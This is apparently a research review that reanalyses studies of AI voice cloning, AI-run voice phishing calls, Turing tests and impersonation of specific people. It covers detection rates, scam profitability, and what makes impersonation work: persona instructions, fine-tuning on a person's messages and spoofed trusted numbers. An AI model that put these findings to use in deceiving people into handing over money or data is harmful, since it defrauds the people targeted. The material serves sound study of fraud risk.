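H is the share of fakes that listeners call fake, and F is the share of real recordings that they call fake. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that listeners call fakes and real recordings "fake" equally often. An unbiased listener with a d′ of 2 would judge 84% of the fakes and 84% of the real recordings correctly. The bias, c, is 0 when listeners favour neither answer and negative when they lean towards "fake".

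These measures are most useful for the largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). It used an online game in which players heard a clip, answered "real" or "fake" and then saw the correct answer. The 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgments, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems. A 2021 version of the game had 472 participants and used fakes from 13 systems.

Between the two versions, accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and have instead come to distrust real speech. Putting their pooled rates into the formulas gives

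2021: d′ = 0.610 − (−0.604) ≈ 1.21, c ≈ 0.00

2026: d′ = 0.559 − (−0.361) ≈ 0.92, c ≈ −0.10

Listeners did become more inclined to answer "fake", but their sensitivity also fell by about a quarter. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have called more recordings of both kinds fake. Listeners with the sensitivity of 2021 who called 35.9% of real recordings fake would have caught about 80% of the fakes, whereas the players of 2026 caught 71%. The extra suspicion seems to have roughly offset the greater difficulty of the fakes, which is why the headline number barely moved.

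People may well be as good at listening for fakes as they were in 2021, but cloned voices now have fewer audible signs that give them away. It would be wrong to conclude from the stable 71% that people are no worse at detecting fakes.

The table puts the main experiments on the same scale, using pooled rates. Lavan and colleagues instead averaged the listeners' individual scores, which gives 1.30 for the generic voices and the same 0.10 as in the table for the clones.

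| Experiment | Fakes called fake | Real called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices | 59% | 19% | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

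### Are people losing trust in real voices?

The growing distrust would be Müller and Choong's most important finding outside the laboratory, because a person who doubts every voice may hang up on a real call from their bank or daughter. There are several reasons to treat this finding with caution.

Better fakes in a test make people doubt the real clips in the same test. The best evidence comes from Lavan and colleagues, who played the same 40 real recordings to two groups on the same day in October 2024. The group that heard them among generic AI voices called 81% of them human, while the group that heard them among clones called only 62% human. That 19-point difference is more than twice the drop that Müller and Choong found over five years. The 2026 game also had better fakes, so its players might be no more suspicious than anyone else when they answer the phone.

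The mix of clips may matter too. The game was meant to play real and fake clips equally often, but the overall accuracy of 68.7% is much closer to the score on fakes than to the score on real speech. It implies that about 65% of the judgments were about fakes. Players who saw the correct answer after every round could have picked up on this, in which case leaning towards "fake" was sensible. (The 2021 scores on real and fake speech were so similar that the same calculation reveals nothing about that year's mix.)

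The real recordings also differed, since two of the three collections used in 2026 came out after the 2021 game. Both games played clips from hard-to-detect systems more often than clips from easy ones, so neither 72.9% nor 71.2% is an average over the fakes that people meet in daily life.

Detection rates differed widely between types of system. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of those from autoregressive language models, which generate speech one small piece at a time. They caught 75.4% from older sequence-to-sequence systems and 76.8% from flow-matching systems, which gradually turn random noise into speech. If we apply the same 35.9% false-alarm rate to each type, d′ is about 0.65 for the commercial services and 1.09 for flow matching. These groups differ in design, training data and probably size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any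 one of them.

Practice seems to help a little. Players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 scored 71.0%. But most people stopped early, and those who continued may have been better from the start. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not improve their ability to identify those voices.

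### Voices reading scam scripts

Most listening tests use neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening seconds of invented scam calls. An AI voice and a human each read four scripts, once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips. The 22 American participants answered "AI", "human" or "unsure" and were right 37.5% of the time. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was about zero.

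Bhatti and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as worse than guessing, because they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. Their clip-by-clip results imply that between about 11% and 21% of answers were "unsure". Without those, accuracy would be somewhere between 42% and 47%, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

Listeners often gave pauses and filler words as their reason for thinking a voice was human. The researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so these couldn't help anyone tell the two apart. Reading an "um" from a script may have made the human speakers sound artificial. Only the delivery varied, and it was either calm or urgent. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI clips and for two of the four calm ones, but this is very weak evidence because there were only four AI clips in each style and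 two human readers.

### Does a larger speech model sound more real?

None of these experiments varied the size of a speech model while keeping everything else the same. In many AI phone systems, the speech model is separate from the language model that chooses the words, so a small speech model can supply the voice for a very large language model.

Amazon's 2024 paper BASE TTS compared speech models of different sizes. Sun and colleagues write that its billion-parameter design, trained on more than 100,000 hours of speech, achieves high quality but requires a great deal of computing. More recent comparisons mostly rely on programs instead of listeners. One program transcribes the generated speech to measure the word error rate, which is the share of words that are wrong in the transcript. Another scores how similar the clone is to the original sample.

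In *Raon-OpenTTS*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.3 billion and 1 billion parameters on the same 510,000 hours of English. This is about as clean a test of model size as anyone has published for speech. They also list results for two sizes of CosyVoice 3, another speech model. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two sizes of MOSS-TTS, which are much further apart. The figures below are for English speech on the same public benchmark, though the two groups may have scored it slightly differently.

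| Model | Parameters | Word errors | Similarity to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raon-OpenTTS | 0.3 billion | 1.95% | 0.687 |
| Raon-OpenTTS | 1 billion | 1.78% | 0.749 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.5 billion | 2.50% | 0.698 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 1.5 billion | 2.21% | 0.720 |
| MOSS-TTS-Nano | 0.1 billion | 4.62% | 0.499 |
| MOSS-TTS | 8 billion | 1.84% | 0.709 |
| Real recordings | not applicable | 2.14% | 0.734 |

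The larger model in every pair has the higher similarity score. When the logarithmic rule is fitted to each pair, a tenfold increase in size raises similarity by about 0.12 for Raon-OpenTTS, 0.05 for CosyVoice 3 and 0.11 for MOSS-TTS. Each family has only two data points, so these fits can't show whether the gains level off.

Across model families, size is a poor guide to word error rate and similarity. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, ZipVoice, with 0.1 billion parameters, has a word error rate of 1.70% and a similarity score of 0.697, about level with the 8-billion-parameter MOSS-TTS. Llasa, also with 8 billion parameters, does worse in Kim and colleagues' comparison, at 3.63% and 0.581. Post-training also improved Guan and colleagues' own model without adding parameters, cutting its word error rate from 1.51% to 1.15% and raising its similarity score from 0.738 to 0.753.

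*Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech model with 488 million parameters, gives more reason to doubt that size helps. Its developers tried larger models and found them barely more intelligible. A version with 1.24 billion parameters, trained from scratch, still hadn't learned to match text to sound by a point in training when the smaller one had. But the developers ran no listening test with many listeners, and a single native speaker made the blind comparisons they used to choose the design.

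The bottom row of the table shows a problem with all of these scores. The larger Raon-OpenTTS model beats real recordings on both measures, even though it can't sound more like the speaker than the speaker does. Its speech is easier for a program to transcribe, and it matches the sample more closely than another recording of the same person would. Kim and colleagues also report that, in their own wider benchmark, the model came first on these automatic scores but second in listener preferences.

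Tang and Groh tested 11 programs that score how similar two voices are. For all 11, listeners answered "same person" less often for high-scoring clones than for real recordings with equally high scores. So part of the gain from a larger model may raise these scores without being audible to people.

### When a listening test runs out of room

A listening test can measure the effect of size only while listeners still catch some fakes. Lavan and colleagues' listeners had an average d′ of 0.10 for clones. If a speech model ten times larger made the clones perfect, the score would fall to 0, and that is all the improvement the test has left to find. Individual listeners' scores had a standard deviation of 0.41, so with 50 people in each of two experiments the typical random error in the difference is

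√(2 × 0.41² / 50) ≈ 0.08

That is nearly as large as the improvement itself. Each experiment would need about 260 listeners to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Any later model would also score about 0, unless it were hyperrealistic, which would push the score below zero.

A flat line across model sizes in a test like this could therefore mean that size makes no difference, or that even the smallest model had already reached the limit. Asking listeners about identity leaves more room for larger models to improve, since Tang and Groh's clones still scored 10 points below real recordings. Testing listeners who know the speaker well would probably leave even more room. Lavan and colleagues suspect that a clone that fools strangers may not convince a partner or a close friend.

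## Scam calls made with AI voices

Someone who mistakes an AI voice for a human one may still refuse the caller's request. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people would comply, using a survey experiment with 4,100 people meant to represent American adults who use the internet. The researchers made scam calls with six voice systems (Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs) and used human callers as a baseline.

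Each participant heard a recording of one call or read its transcript. There were five stories: an account problem supposedly from MasterCard, another supposedly from Gmail, a request for a donation, and two involving family, "police-grandma" and a sister in distress. The sister's voice was cloned with ElevenLabs. Combining the stories, voices and formats gave 37 conditions, or about 110 people in each if the groups were equal. Participants rated the caller on qualities such as persuasiveness and likeness to a human, and said whether they would comply. The researchers also interviewed 12 people.

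The six systems come from different developers, so even a clear ranking wouldn't isolate the effect of model size. The experiment is more useful for what it suggests about voices, stories and the cost of a call.

### What the 16.5% counts

After hearing or reading one scam call, 16.5% of participants across all five stories answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would comply. Heiding and colleagues call this a compliance rate, but it includes people who were unsure, and no participant actually handed anything over.

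The 16.5% includes participants who answered "unsure". If they made up two thirds of that figure, only 5.5% of participants said they would comply. In real life, an unsure person might stall or call a relative to check, but they might also give in, since a live caller can exploit hesitation in a way a recording can't. Combining the two answers is defensible as a measure of who is at risk, but not as an estimate of how many people would pay.

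Hypothetical answers could also be wrong in either direction. Saying "yes" in a survey carries no risk, which may push the figure up, but many people believe they would never fall for a scam, which pushes it down. Yu and colleagues' live agent got 52% of listeners to comply. Those listeners were older and heard a different story, so the gap doesn't prove that surveys underestimate the danger, but it is a good reason not to treat 16.5% as an upper limit.

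The survey also leaves out everyone who wouldn't have answered the phone. If only 15% of people pick up, 16.5% of listeners is about 2.5% of everyone called.

### The cloned sister

The story about a sister in distress had the highest share of "yes" or "unsure" answers, at 36.1%. Heiding and colleagues compare the stories using odds, meaning the share who would or might comply divided by the share who wouldn't. The odds for the sister story were 5.33 times those for the MasterCard story.

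The sister's odds of compliance were 5.33 times MasterCard's, which means a little under four times as many people complied. With a share of 36.1%, the sister's odds are 0.361 / 0.639 ≈ 0.565. Dividing by 5.33 gives MasterCard odds of 0.106, or a share of 0.106 / 1.106 ≈ 9.6%. The other shares in the table are calculated the same way, assuming that the published ratios are plain comparisons without statistical adjustments.

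| Story | Odds compared with MasterCard | "Yes" or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| MasterCard | 1 | about 10% (calculated) |
| Gmail | no significant difference | not calculated |
| Donation | about 3 | about 24% (calculated) |
| Police-grandma | 3.1 | about 25% (calculated) |
| Sister in distress, cloned voice | 5.33 | 36.1% (reported) |

The last row does not isolate the effect of voice cloning, because the cloned voice came with the most emotional story of the five. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to test the same plea in an ordinary voice.

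The listeners almost certainly didn't know the cloned person either. They were a national sample hearing a ready-made recording, so they had to imagine that a stranger was their sister. To somebody who has never heard the original, a clone is just another realistic voice. We can therefore learn very little from the 36.1% about how a mother would react to a clone of her own daughter's voice. She might notice that something is off, or she might be too panicked to care.

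A stranger asking for charity did about as well as the cloned voice of a sister. When a human read the donation appeal, 32.6% of people answered "yes" or "unsure", a difference of 3.5 percentage points from the cloned sister's rate. That is smaller than the typical random error in such a difference, which is around 6 percentage points with about 110 people per condition.

The best evidence on the effect of the story comes from the MasterCard, Gmail and donation calls, which all used the same five AI voices. The odds still tripled for donations, so the story or the request must be responsible. Perhaps people find it more normal to give to charity after a phone call than to sort out a card problem with an unknown caller.

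### Does persuasiveness explain compliance?

Of the ratings participants gave, persuasiveness best predicted compliance, whether or not they thought the caller was an AI. Heiding and colleagues take this to mean that the content and delivery of the message matter more than a perfect voice.

They may be right, and the donation result supports them, but the ratings are weak evidence. Each participant rated the caller's persuasiveness and said whether they would comply right after the call. Someone inclined to say yes will naturally describe the caller as persuasive, so the correlation may mostly show that people's answers are consistent with each other.

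Ratings of how human the voices sounded were also unlikely to predict much, because participants found most of the voices very human-like, and a rating that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in anything else. A robotic voice might still have ruined the scam. A better test would give one group a strong script and another a weak one, use both a good voice and a poor one for each script, and compare what the groups do.

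In neutral clips with no scam, listeners rated Sesame's voice and an ElevenLabs clone about as human-like as a real person. When the clips contained a scam, ratings of AI callers fell on every measure, in both recordings and transcripts. Transcripts have no voice, so the scam itself must have caused at least some of the suspicion. But several of the 12 interviewees said the AI voices made them more suspicious than the same words in writing.

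It is less clear whether AI voices are as good as human voices at getting people to comply. The human-read donation appeal had a compliance rate of 32.6%, compared with roughly 24% for the donation story as a whole. That hints at an advantage for the human voice, but one condition with about 110 people is not enough to confirm it.

### Hearing AI everywhere

Listeners correctly identified 70.3% of the AI voices, but they recognised the human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. If all the other answers were "AI", listeners called real people AI 54.2% to 75.7% of the time, so the 70.3% is weak evidence that they could tell the two apart.

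Sensitivity (d′) comes out close to zero:

human recording that listeners judged best: d′ = z(0.703) − z(0.542) ≈ 0.53 − 0.11 = 0.42

human recording that listeners judged worst: d′ = z(0.703) − z(0.757) ≈ 0.53 − 0.70 = −0.17

The negative value means that listeners called that human "AI" more often than they did the actual AI voices. They were strongly biased towards answering "AI", with c between about −0.3 and −0.6, compared with −0.10 in Müller and Choong's 2026 game. The 70.3% therefore mostly reflects this bias. Bhatti and colleagues also found a d′ of about zero for scam scripts, in a much smaller experiment.

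Sesame was the hardest system to detect, at 66.3%. That is still a majority, but it falls inside the range for real people.

Frequent AI users were no better at detection, scoring 51.2% compared with 54.4% for participants who never used AI. Both scores are far below 70.3%, so they presumably cover more than the voice recordings. Suspecting that a caller is an AI may not offer much protection, because many legitimate companies now use AI on the phone.

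### Calls that answer back

The people in this survey couldn't ask the caller a question. Two years earlier, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues had tested ViKing, a system that held live phone conversations, in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). ViKing turned the listener's speech into text, used a language model to write a reply, and spoke the reply in a synthetic voice.

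The 240 participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played an employee of an invented company and had access to made-up information, some of it sensitive. Before the call, four groups received increasingly explicit warnings about vishing (voice phishing).

ViKing got sensitive information from 52% of the 240 participants. The rate was 77% in the group that got no warning and 33% in the group that got the strongest warning. If each group had about 60 people, the margin of error on that 44-point difference is about 16 points either way, so the warnings clearly lowered the rate. About 68% of participants found the conversation realistic, and 46% found the caller mostly or highly credible.

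The high rates don't transfer to real victims, as Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge. Participants gave away a fictional company's secrets and lost nothing by it. Those in the unwarned group may also have thought that being helpful on the phone was part of their role. ViKing made all the calls, so there is no human baseline to compare with its 52%.

The effect of the warnings is more believable than the rates, because every group played the same game. But a third of people still gave in just after reading the strongest warning, which described this exact danger.

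ViKing's cost per successful call ranged from $0.50 to $1.16. Nearly all of that range comes from the success rates. Multiplying each cost by its success rate gives

$0.50 × 0.77 ≈ $0.39 per call

$1.16 × 0.33 ≈ $0.38 per call

Each call cost about the same regardless of who received it, but warnings raised the cost per successful call because fewer calls succeeded. The figures exclude what a real fraudster would spend to turn stolen information into money.

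While building ViKing, Figueiredo and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave better replies than the older GPT-3.5 but needed more computing power and cost more. They chose GPT-4 Turbo, which was faster and cheaper than GPT-4. All three models are long out of date, and the comparison was a judgement made during development, not a result from the 240 calls. The trade-off between quality and speed remains. On the telephone, a pause before every answer reveals that the caller is a machine, so a larger model that takes longer to reply could do worse there than in a text chat, even if its replies are better worded.

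Studies of live AI calls are no longer limited to small samples. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, describes an experiment in which AI callers discussed politics with 4,300 American adults. The sample was about as large as the vishing survey's, and participants could talk back to the caller. Whether the caller sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference to persuasion.

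### A familiar voice from a familiar number

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested cloned voices of people the listener knew, using seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair provided their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from a trusted number. Neither the survey nor ViKing used the voice of someone the listener knew. Tu and colleagues changed the displayed number in their 2019 calls, but always used an unfamiliar voice.

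The study describes the combination as highly persuasive in getting people to comply with the request. It used thematic analysis, looking for recurring themes in what participants said, and gives no compliance rate. Only seven people received calls, so a rate would be imprecise. Even if all seven had complied, the result would be statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 59%.

Still, these calls are some evidence that voice clones can convince people close to the speaker, which Lavan and colleagues doubted. The trusted number may be much of the reason the calls were convincing. Someone who sees their sister's name on the screen already believes she is calling, and will probably blame an odd-sounding voice on a bad line. Every call combined a cloned voice with a trusted number, so the study can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

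Participants thought the scam would work best in a family emergency. The only immediate defence they could see was a family codeword that a scammer would struggle to guess.

### The price of a caller

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger of current AI vishing is its low cost, not any superhuman power to persuade. Their estimate compares what an hour of calling brings in with what it costs:

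profit per hour = (successful calls per hour × average amount taken) − cost of the caller per hour

A human caller paid American wages loses the scammer $27 an hour. Three of the six AI systems also lose money, and the other three make between $1 and $3 an hour. Building the system adds an upfront cost of $16,120, based on the researchers' estimate of 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour.

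For the three profitable systems, they calculate that recovering the $16,120 would take 226, 282 and 655 days of continuous calling. These figures assume calling 24 hours a day, because $16,120 spread over 226 full days is $2.97 an hour, and over 655 days it is $1.03, which matches the stated profits. But few people will discuss their bank account in the middle of the night. With eight hours of calling a day, recovering the money would take nearly two years for the best system and more than five for the worst.

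However, the fraudster pays for development only once, and the program can hold many calls at the same time. Ten simultaneous calls would cut the wait to a tenth. Criminals can also buy a system instead of building one. *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026), a report by the security company Abnormal AI, found a kit with AI callers on sale for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. The $4,000 is about a quarter of the estimated $16,120 development cost, so the cost of development is not much of a barrier.

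The hourly profit estimate is less reliable because a margin of $1 to $3 depends heavily on the success rate, which no one has measured on real victims. In a made-up example, a system takes in $8 an hour and costs $6 to run. If a quarter fewer people pay than expected, income falls to $6 and the profit is gone. Cheaper computing would also quickly widen the margin, which could make many more frauds worthwhile without any model becoming more convincing. A danger threshold based only on persuasive ability would not account for this effect.

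### Cheap and forced labour

The $27 loss reflects American wages more than it reflects AI. Much phone fraud comes from places where labour costs far less. Heiding, the survey's lead author, wrote in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though Heiding expects this to change in the coming years. The worker's calls would have to bring in more than $5 an hour to be more profitable than the best AI system, which makes a profit of about $3.

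AI automation of scams is further along in email than in phone calls. In an experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked the link in fully automated AI phishing emails, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group. According to Heiding, AI is cheaper for this than even scammers in lower-income countries. An email costs almost nothing to write and send, while a phone call occupies a voice system for minutes, even if it fails.

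Some callers are forced to do the work. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) describes a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, in which Eric Huber of TD Bank said that many of the workers were trafficked people held in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, who faced punishment if they missed their quotas. This is a second-hand account of one bank's view. If it is right, an hourly wage is the wrong figure to put in the formula, because an extra hour of calling may cost the people who run a compound little beyond food and guards.

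When workers are captive, AI saves hardly any wages, but it can still make each worker more productive. Huber said the tools suggest replies to the worker rather than automate the scam. Translation software lets someone who speaks one or two languages write to a victim in another. The relevant measure here is what researchers call uplift, which compares a worker with AI to the same worker without it. Heiding and colleagues' model doesn't measure uplift because it compares a worker with a machine.

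Model size could matter even when a person sends the messages or makes the call, because a language model may be writing the words.

### The Odido call

News reports of scam calls with cloned voices are easy to find, such as Arshad (2026), *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. It is harder to confirm afterwards that the voice was a clone. Unless someone recorded the call, the only evidence of how the voice sounded is the memory of a frightened person, who can also mistake a stranger sobbing on a bad line for their daughter.

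One of the better-documented phone scams of 2026 did not use an AI voice. A hacker stole the personal information of more than six million people from Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, in one of the largest data thefts in the country's history. Whittaker (2026) reports in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's* that the Dutch authorities have confirmed the hacker phoned a customer support agent and used a phishing page to capture the agent's login details. The security researcher Troy Hunt described the method as "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." In September the police released a reconstruction of the call with the hacker's real voice, speaking Dutch, and asked the public to help identify the speaker.

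A model of profit per hour is of little use in analyzing a theft like this. When one successful call yields the records of six million people, hiring a caller is worthwhile even if the caller costs $27 an hour more than an ordinary scam brings in. Replacing that caller with a cheaper machine would save the thief almost nothing. An AI caller would help only if it were more likely than a skilled human to convince the support agent, and neither the survey nor ViKing tested that.

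## Impersonation in writing, from five-minute chats to week-long friendships

Written experiments come closer than telephone experiments to measuring the language model itself, because on the telephone the impersonation also depends on the voice that reads out the model's words.

### Passing as human in a typed chat

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at the same time and decide within five minutes which was the person. The players were 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people paid through Prolific. Each played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as the human competing with the machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give the final results from 1,023 games and add a third experiment with 15-minute chats.

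This is a harder test for the machine than a chat with a single unknown partner, because the interrogator can compare the machine with a person. It also has a natural pass mark of 50%, since the interrogator must pick one of the two as the human, and a machine that nobody can tell from a person would be picked half the time.

Two models took the test under two sets of instructions. The minimal set told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. The fuller set also gave it a persona to adopt, a young character with a particular personality and writing style.

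| Model | Games won, minimal instructions | Games won, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 5 minutes | 50 of 141 (35%) | 185 of 254 (73%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 5 minutes | 47 of 123 (38%) | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| GPT-4o, 5 minutes | 27 of 125 (22%) | not tested |
| GPT-5, 15 minutes | not tested | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 15 minutes | not tested | 84 of 151 (56%) |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games.

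OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, so the table can't show an effect of size. It does show that which model did better depended on the instructions. With minimal instructions, Llama was 3 percentage points ahead, which is well within random error. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was 17 points ahead. The persona added about 19 points more to GPT-4.5's score than to Llama's, with a typical random error of about 7 points. That error estimate treats the games as independent, so it may be slightly too low, because each person judged several.

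Someone who compared small and large models using only minimal instructions could therefore conclude that size makes no difference, even though the larger model would have done better with better instructions. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out what that requires. A fraudster can tell them in the instructions, which takes no extra computing power.

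Jones and Bergen piloted five sets of instructions and seven models, then chose the combination of persona and two main models that did best. The 73% is therefore a good estimate of what a well-directed model could do at the time, but not of what a typical one would do.

A model can score above 50%, meaning interrogators picked it over the real human more often than not, because they were comparing each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. The human players also had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen think these players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been given one.

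For the 15-minute games, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, while GPT-4.5 had won 76% of its five-minute games with Prolific participants. The extra time may explain some of this gap, since Llama's score also fell, from 65% to 56%, though that drop could be chance. In the long games, GPT-5 led Llama by 4 points, less than the typical random error of 6 points. So there is no sign that a newer, generally more capable model is better at passing as human once both models have a good persona.

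Two other experiments were much smaller. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a language model. In 36 games, judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. Excluding the undecided games, judges were correct 52% of the time (95% confidence interval 35% to 67%), so the test was too small to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where everyone judged everyone else, and people sometimes mistook models for humans.

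Jones and Bergen's interrogators were no more accurate if they knew a lot about language models or frequently used chatbots. The San Diego students did somewhat better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about things that students on the same campus would know. Someone pretending to be a particular friend faces many more questions about shared knowledge.

### Imitating one particular person

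*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pass as specific people to those who knew them. The models imitated 12 people. Each of 114 participants chatted for three minutes with either somebody they knew or a model posing as that person, then said which they thought it was.

The researchers gave three commercial models instructions, a sample of the person's chats and a way to look up facts from old messages. They also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, further on the person's own messages and gave it the same kind of memory.

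| Who was chatting | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 5% |
| o1, instructions only | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions only | 25% |
| Llama 8B, trained on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 8B, trained on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama 8B, trained on the full set | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The developers of the three commercial models haven't published their sizes, but all three are presumably far larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which still did best. The fully trained Llama's 19-point lead over Claude is about three times the typical random error in that gap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

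Size may still help with imitation. Shi and colleagues didn't train a large model on the same messages, and it might have beaten the small one. But they showed that personal data can more than make up for a large difference in size. With the size fixed at 8 billion parameters, more messages raised the score from 25% to 44%, a bigger effect than most of those from size in the speech models above.

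Participants who knew that they might be talking to a machine accepted their real friend as genuine in only 71% of chats (last row). A model that imitated the friend perfectly would presumably also have scored about 71%, so 44% is closer to the maximum than it looks.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model and ten years of one volunteer's messages. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply to a question mixed with replies from several versions of the model, and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven acquaintances put the real reply first most often. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, significantly preferred one version's replies to the real ones.

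The version the strangers liked had no extra training on the volunteer's messages and could only look them up. Extra training mostly helped with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while looking up old messages helped with questions about opinions. Acquaintances found versions that did both the most convincing. The experiment is a case study with one volunteer and one size of model, and its p-values were calculated as if many rankings by the same few people were independent.

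Neither experiment measured how well a human could do the same job, but Wellyanto and colleagues did. When one friend posed as another in a separate group of 30 students, the impostor won 13 of 30 rounds (43%). The AI won less often against the real author, in 7 of 20 rounds (35%), but the difference of 8 points is smaller than its typical random error of 14 points. When the AI and one of the author's friends both claimed to be the author, interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds, which could also be chance.

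The AI tended to give itself away by overdoing the author's habits. Interrogators complained that it used too many emojis and repeated the same greeting three times. It also avoided arguments that the real author would have joined. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 participants said they hadn't suspected an AI, although interrogators who notice something odd may blame a bad human impostor.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so larger comparisons of models use programs that estimate whether two texts have the same author. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models on the styles of 400 ordinary authors. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then asked for a new text in the same style. The table shows the share of these new texts that the program attributed to the right author.

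| Model | Parameters | News | Emails | Forums | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 97% | 96% | 56% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 95% | 96% | 65% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 97% | 96% | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | not published | 95% | 97% | 60% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | not published, larger than mini | 95% | 96% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-4o without writing samples | as above | 93% | 85% | 57% | 8% |

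The news and email columns are almost no use for measuring imitation of style. GPT-4o scored 93% on news with no samples of the author's writing, so the program must have been responding largely to the topic and the type of text. Forums and blogs leave more room for improvement. GPT-4o beats GPT-4o-mini by 3 points on forums and 1 point on blogs. These leads are tiny, but probably real, because each column covers thousands of texts. DeepSeek-V3 has 25 times as many parameters as Gemma 3, although it uses only 37 billion of them for any one word. It scores 4 points higher than Gemma 3 on blogs and 6 points lower on forums.

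More recent models still have trouble impersonating individual writers. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested whether six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 people who wrote product reviews in a consistent style. Most of the models produced texts that resembled their own writing more than the reviewer's. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but the researchers found that it had reused whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human authors repeat themselves.

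Copying might be good enough for a fraudster writing a short greeting, but it would be less useful for a message that has to request something the real person never asked for.

*PersonalBench* (2026) also found that the model's own habits dominate, though texts imitating the same author shared some traits. *Back in Style* (2026), which studied invented characters instead of real people, reports that larger or more capable models are not necessarily better at keeping to a given style. More detailed descriptions of the characters' speech helped the least capable of the Claude models the most.

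Models have also had limited success at imitating a specific person's opinions. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models given detailed information about a person predicted that person's answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, and 0.629 for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that models' answers to personality questionnaires mostly stayed close to the population average, with GPT-4 a limited exception.

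A stereotype may still be enough for a scam. An impostor who writes to a mother as her daughter needs to know the daughter's name and perhaps where she is travelling, but probably won't need to answer a personality questionnaire the way she would.

### Phishing emails

Phishing emails usually need much less imitation than a chat, because the recipient only has to believe one message. The 54% click rate for fully automated AI emails comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Spear phishing means phishing that targets a particular person, and the AI system in this trial first gathered information about each target. The 101 participants were in four groups:

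| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
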